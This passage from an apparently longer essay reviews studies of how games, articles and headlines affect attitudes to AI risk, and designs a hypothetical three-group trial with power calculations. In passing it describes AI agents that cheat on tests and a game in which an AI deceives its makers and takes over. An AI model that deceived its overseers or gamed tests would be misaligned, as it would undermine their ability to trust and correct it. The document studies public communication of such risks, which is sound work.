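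To find out whether mixing mattered, Kaufman and Flanagan tested another 232 children. Some played with five bias cards out of 12, some with nine, and some played *Apples to Apples*, a similar party game that isn't about bias. Afterwards, the children drew a capital E on their own foreheads. According to earlier research, people who draw the E so that others can read it are more inclined to take another person's perspective. Of the children who played with five bias cards, 89 percent drew it this way, compared with 63 percent of those who played with nine and 29 percent of those who played *Apples to Apples*. Kaufman and Flanagan concluded that the game was more effective with fewer bias cards.

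These differences are surprisingly large for one session of a card game, but the statistics are weaker than the percentages suggest. The children played in 48 groups, and the analysis counts each group as one result. Kaufman and Flanagan report that chance would produce such a difference in the forehead test less than 5 percent of the time, but if the test covered all three conditions, the figure they give works out at about 7 percent. The study also measured a general habit of taking other people's perspective, not prejudice against girls in science. The result is encouraging, but other researchers should repeat it before designers rely on it.

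Another of their games, *Buffalo*, hides its purpose almost completely. Players turn over an adjective and a noun, such as "tattooed" and "visionary", and race to name a real or fictional person who fits. The surprising combinations are supposed to weaken players' stereotypes. In one experiment, 201 high school students answered questions either before or after playing. Those who had already played reported a stronger motivation to avoid prejudice (7.36 versus 6.35 on a nine-point scale). But the comparison group hadn't played anything yet, so any hour of fun with classmates might have had the same effect.

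Kaufman and Flanagan also ran small pilot studies in which they changed only how they described *Awkward Moment*. They told some groups that the game was about "awkward social stereotypes" and others that it was about "awkward social situations". Groups who heard the word "stereotypes" had less fun. In those groups, 30 percent of players made a female character the scientist, compared with 57 percent in the others. With 20 groups in total, the second difference could easily be due to chance. A maker of an AI game could repeat this test with little effort by showing half the visitors a page that promises a warning about AI and the other half a page that promises a story.

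Fiction may also help by putting some distance between players and a sensitive subject. Kaufman and Flanagan made two versions of a board game about the spread of disease, one realistic and one about a zombie plague. Players of the zombie version felt more empathy for people with infectious diseases, apparently because they enjoyed the game more and were more absorbed in it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that *Spent* players felt more empathy if the game seemed realistic, since a zombie story can still feel real to someone absorbed in it. The result suggests that designers shouldn't assume a sober, literal treatment of AI will move people most.

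LC wants to use the same approach in *Rundown*, whose title and opening wouldn't mention the environment. LC hopes players will become involved in running the data centre before they feel lectured. That could work for a broad attitude, such as concern about how much electricity AI uses, but it is less suitable for a specific claim. Almost none of the people who tested *Buffalo* connected it with prejudice, and they didn't need to. But a game meant to teach that an AI agent can cheat on a test fails if the player never notices the cheating. Kaufman and Flanagan recommend a more direct approach for teaching facts or particular actions, and say that hiding the message is less necessary when the audience is already receptive.

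A hidden purpose is also awkward in a game about manipulation. Kaufman and Flanagan write openly of getting around players' psychological defences. A designer who did this to make people object to AI systems influencing them without their knowledge would be using much the same method as those systems. Telling players the purpose afterwards would be more honest but might weaken the effect, and nobody could know whether it did without testing the players again. The experiments with *Awkward Moment* and *Buffalo* measured players only once, straight after the game or, in some control groups, before it.

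### Becoming suspicious of everything

A game about misinformation needs to teach judgement as well as concern. *Breaking the News* (2025), by Huiyun Tang, LC and colleagues, is a game that uses a language model and lets players be an influencer or a journalist. LC cites it in the proposal for *Rundown*. One idea behind letting players practise deception is inoculation. The game exposes people to a manipulative trick in a harmless setting so that they will recognise it later, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ.

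But a player who has spent an evening inventing false stories may simply become more suspicious of all news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mia and Tom each read ten true headlines and ten false ones before playing a misinformation game, and another 20 of the same difficulty afterwards. Before playing, they have identical scores:

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Correct judgements out of 20 |
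|---|---|---|---|
| Mia and Tom before playing | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Mia after playing | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Tom after playing | 6 | 2 | 14 |

Mia has become better at telling true headlines from false ones, an ability that researchers call discrimination. Tom has become more suspicious of both kinds, rejecting two more false headlines than before but also two more true ones, so he makes as many mistakes as he did at the start. A researcher who showed them only false headlines would report that the game had helped them equally.

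Tom's suspicion would do more harm outside the test, because most of the news people read isn't false. Out of 100 headlines, 90 of them true, he would have judged 78 correctly before playing (72 true and six false) but only 62 afterwards (54 true and eight false). Mia would go from 78 to 80. A delayed test also needs both true and false headlines, since a player might forget how the tricks work but remember to distrust the news.

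The same problem affects games that warn people about AI. A player who finishes *Orwell* or *AI Guardians* determined never to trust a computer's judgement has learned to be suspicious, which is easier than learning when an AI is wrong. To test which of these players have learned, a researcher could show them ten accurate AI summaries and ten that misrepresent their sources, along with the sources themselves. A player who rejected all 20 would catch every distortion, but would be no better at telling accurate summaries from inaccurate ones than a player who accepted them all.

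## Measuring whether players keep a message about AI risk

There appears to be no published controlled trial of any game about AI surveillance or an AI takeover, including *Orwell* and *AI Guardians*, and no study that questioned players of one again weeks later. The closest tests are of games about biased AI.

In *Echoes of Algorithm*, the player is a journalist who investigates why a company keeps rejecting a well-qualified woman. The personnel manager says the hiring software is free of human prejudice. An engineer explains that the software learned from past decisions and can discriminate even if the company removes gender from the data. The chief executive admits the problem only when the player presents the right evidence. In *Exploring algorithmic bias through games*, Li (2025) questioned 42 university students immediately before and after they played. On a five-point scale, their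 rating of their own knowledge rose from 3.72 to 4.01, and their sense that algorithms can be unfair rose from 3.40 to 3.83.

Li reports effect sizes of 0.56 for knowledge and 0.49 for fairness, both medium by convention. The 0.56 is the gain divided by how much people's gains varied. Dividing the gain by the spread of their scores, the usual method for comparing two groups, gives about 0.42. The bigger problem is that Li had no control group, and the knowledge questions mostly measured confidence. For example, Li asked students whether they knew what "systemic bias" meant. Another question had a right answer, which 84 percent chose, but Li asked it only after the game. The share of students who rejected the idea that algorithms deserve more trust than people rose from 36 to 67 percent, which could reflect better judgement or a general suspicion of algorithms.

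*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!"* (2025) studied 30 people who played an hour-long party game about image generators. The researchers graded each player's understanding before and after the game as accurate, flawed or missing, so players got no credit for being confidently wrong. *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (2026) asked learners at a summer workshop, before and after a game, whether they thought bias in AI was harmless and why. The workshop had covered stereotypes and algorithmic bias before the game.

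The best model for a trial is a study of interactive articles, which aren't quite games. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 605 Americans to three groups. The first used an interactive tutorial about AI, in which they could change a dataset and see how the AI's classifications changed. The second read the same explanations in a PDF, and the third got no tutorial. After adjusting for earlier scores, the PDF group scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group on a test scored from 0 to 1, and the group with no tutorial scored 0.04 lower than the interactive group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

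The interactive group beat the group with no tutorial on questions about AI topics they hadn't studied, but its lead over the readers was again too small to rule out chance. On one topic, people with no tutorial improved from 0.46 to 0.58, perhaps because the first test had prompted them to think. Zhao and colleagues didn't test anyone again later.

*When citizens and researchers learn from a serious game* (Brückmann, El-Ajou and Stadelmann-Steffen, 2026) reports a Swiss experiment that built a full game about energy into a large population survey. Playing had no significant general effect on people's support for energy policies or their sense of efficacy, roughly the feeling that they can understand and influence an issue. But it did shift support for particular energy sources in the direction the game implied. A researcher who asks players only how worried they are about AI in general could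 miss a change of this kind.

### Articles, videos and headlines about AI risk

Researchers have tested articles and videos about AI risk more often than games. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, began surveying people in December 2022. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do it. They then read an article or watched a video about AI risk and answered again.

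Alexia Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* covers ten such surveys, each with 50 people. Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as raised if they added AI to their list or moved it up. Between 26 and 64 percent of participants did so, depending on the article or video, and the average was 40 percent. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

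In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more media items on 350 Americans. A piece from *The Economist* raised awareness in 52 percent of the people who saw it, and two from Fox News did so in about 30 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, while another *Time* article raised it by about four. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. But the items also differed in content, and with 50 people per item, a result near 50 percent can easily be off by 14 points.

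None of these surveys had a control group. Someone who has just watched a video about extinction by AI and then has to list causes of extinction will naturally think of AI, whether or not the video convinced them. The Observatory also never surveyed the same people again. Georgiadis mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but did not measure whether these effects did.

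*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw no headlines. The headlines about existential risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

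Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for critics' claim that such stories distract people from the harms AI already causes. In one experiment, the headlines about existential risk lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In a larger experiment, the ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

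This result suggests that a takeover game probably wouldn't make players stop caring about biased hiring software, although an evening of play might affect people differently from five headlines. The result also applies only to individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existential stories could still influence which problems institutions fund and regulate.

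A message can raise concern without making AI a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least, while those about risks to jobs and children mobilised them most.

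Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining the subjects in a story that starts with jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face attack and ends with future catastrophes. The firm based this on playing messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. A game could easily follow that order. But the focus groups measured immediate reactions, and there was no comparison group to show whether a different order would have worked as well.

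Counterarguments matter too. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reported a casual poll on arguments for AI risk and called the results "very confusing". A commenter on the post noted that adding counterarguments had reversed the direction of the effect. Games often include a character who insists that the AI is safe, so a designer can't assume that players will react to the whole story as they would to its warning alone.

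### A trial with three groups

Suppose a researcher wants to test a 20-minute text game in which an AI deceives its makers and takes over. A week before anyone plays, participants fill in a questionnaire about several technologies, including AI. The researcher then randomly assigns each person to play the game, read the same story as plain text, or play an unrelated game of similar length. Everyone answers questions right afterwards and again eight weeks later.

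Comparing the warning game with the unrelated game shows its overall effect, and comparing it with the text shows what playing added. Researchers can use the second comparison to answer Bogost's question of why anyone should make a game if a text can convey the message. Since the story branches, each reader should get the exact route that one of the players took. Otherwise, players and readers might differ because they saw different scenes.

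The first question should be an open one, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" Players and readers should then explain, in their own words, what the story was trying to tell them. Both questions must come before any that mention surveillance or AI takeovers, which would give people the answer. Open questions also let people explain why they disagree with a claim, which a rating scale would not show. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted people's reasons for rejecting the claim that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, given by 36 percent of them, was that other problems mattered more.

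Two people who don't know which group an answer came from would sort the answers by danger: people using AI to control others, automated decisions that nobody can contest, and loss of control over AI. "The company used AI to spy on its workers" belongs in the first category, and "It lied to its makers until they couldn't stop it" belongs in the third. "Technology is scary" fits none of them, and some answers will fit several. If the two people often disagree, the categories need clearer rules.

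For this game, the share of people who named loss of control might look like this, with invented figures:

| Group | Straight afterwards | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Warning game | 60% | 36% |
| Same story as text | 54% | 34% |
| Unrelated game | 12% | 18% |

The warning game's effect falls from 48 percentage points at first to 18 after eight weeks, and the text's effect falls from 42 to 16. Most of what people took from the story has faded, and playing the game added only 6 points over reading the text at first and 2 later. The researcher would also check whether players mention other dangers. If they had become just as likely to mention surveillance, which isn't in the story, the game may have made them uneasy about AI without teaching them what the danger was.

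Players may be able to name a danger without believing in it, so the trial also needs rating scales. A researcher could adapt the survey for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which has separate questions on loss of human control and on who is responsible for harm. Participants could also rank AI among other political issues. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their measures, which would show whether players take action as well as worry about AI.

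### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends mostly on the size of the effect. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved answers by 0.25 points on one five-point scale. If the spread of answers (the standard deviation) was about 1.2 points, which is only a guess, that is an effect size d of about 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a spread of 2.5 points, the same effect would be half a point. To compare two equal groups, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

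n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 392, or 393 if the two constants aren't rounded. That is how many must answer at the eight-week follow-up. If 30 percent drop out, the researcher has to enrol 393 / 0.7, which rounds up to 562.

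If the effect halves over the eight weeks, d falls to 0.1. The formula divides by d squared, so half the effect takes four times as many people:

| Effect at follow-up | Needed per group | Enrolled per group | Enrolled in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 562 | 1,686 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,243 | 6,729 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,972 | 26,916 |

The last row matters because playing a game may have only slightly more effect than reading a text. If the game has an effect of 0.15 and the text 0.1, the difference is only 0.05, and a trial with 1,570 people in each group would probably miss it. Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference between interactive and static tutorials, but with about 200 people in each condition, they could have missed a small one.

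Correcting for multiple comparisons further increases the number of people the trial needs. Three groups make three pairs, and testing each pair at the 5 percent level raises the overall chance of a false positive above 5 percent. The simplest correction tests each pair at a third of 5 percent, which replaces the 1.96 with about 2.39. To detect an effect of 0.1, the trial then needs 2,094 people per group at follow-up and 2,992 per group at the start. Testing all three dangers separately would require even more people.

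Adjusting for people's answers to the questionnaire before the game can also reduce the number of people needed. If those answers have a correlation of 0.6 with the answers at follow-up, the number falls by 36 percent, from 1,570 to 1,005 before any correction. A well-funded organisation could afford even the larger trials. Zhao and colleagues paid $4 to each person who took a tutorial. At that rate, paying 6,729 people once would cost about $27,000, plus the cost of the follow-up and the recruitment site's fees.

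### What could spoil the result

Recruiting through the game's own page or an AI safety forum would bring in people who already agree with the game's message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 93 percent agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left about six people to persuade. In a 2023 national poll, 70 percent agreed.

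The same audience gave higher estimates of the risk itself after the talk, but newcomers and experts responded differently. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These groups are small, but the difference suggests that a game's measured effect could depend heavily on who takes part.

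A better source of participants would be a randomly selected panel, like the one behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 American adults that summer. The trial would then show how the game affects ordinary people who play it, though not whether they would ever choose to play.

A game that doesn't change players' concern can look effective if the less concerned players quit. Suppose 100 people start the game, half with a concern score of 8 and half with a score of 4, so the average is 6. Nobody's score changes, but 30 of the less concerned people get bored and leave. The average among the remaining 70 is 6.9. If nobody quits the unrelated game, its players still average 6, and the warning game seems to have raised concern by almost a point. Li received 61 responses, but only 49 people completed the questions, and we can't tell from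 the published averages whether those who stopped were less interested in bias.

To avoid this, the researcher should pay people for answering the questions whether or not they finish the game, and count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. This understates the game's effect on people who play to the end, but gives a more accurate picture of its effect on people who open it at home. It doesn't help with people who ignore the follow-up eight weeks later, but the researcher can at least use the answers they gave before playing to check whether the same kinds of people dropped out of each group.

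Participants may also guess what the researcher wants, as the smartwatch players could. In Noah Wilson's pilot study, 52 percent of people who read a three-minute article about superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the article plainly encouraged that answer. Kestin and Soares used anonymous polling but acknowledge that their audience may have felt pressure to report higher estimates.

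Decoy questions, like those in the smartwatch study, would make the purpose less obvious, as would sending the follow-up as a separate survey that doesn't mention the game. At the end, researchers can ask participants what they think the study was about. If the effect appears only among those who guessed correctly, it is probably weak evidence. The story gives players and readers much the same hint about the purpose, so guessing affects the comparison between them less than the comparison with the unrelated game.

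Finally, real events can change people's views during the eight weeks. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks the share of Americans who mention AI when asked to list possible causes of extinction. That share was 7 percent in December 2022, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026, and respondents saw no article or video before answering. The Observatory calls its method rough, but thinks a summer of news about rogue AI may explain part of the latest rise. A trial that began in early July 2026 would have been under way during the Hugging Face attack.

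People who play the unrelated game hear the same news about AI, so comparing the groups removes the news's average effect, as long as they all take part at the same time. But if everyone learns from the news that an AI agent can deceive its makers, the groups will end up with similar answers even if the players remember the game perfectly. The game may also help players understand the news, which would make the game's effect last longer than it would have when there was little AI news. The researcher could ask people at follow-up which AI stories they had heard, and repeat the trial at another time to see whether the effect fades at the same rate.
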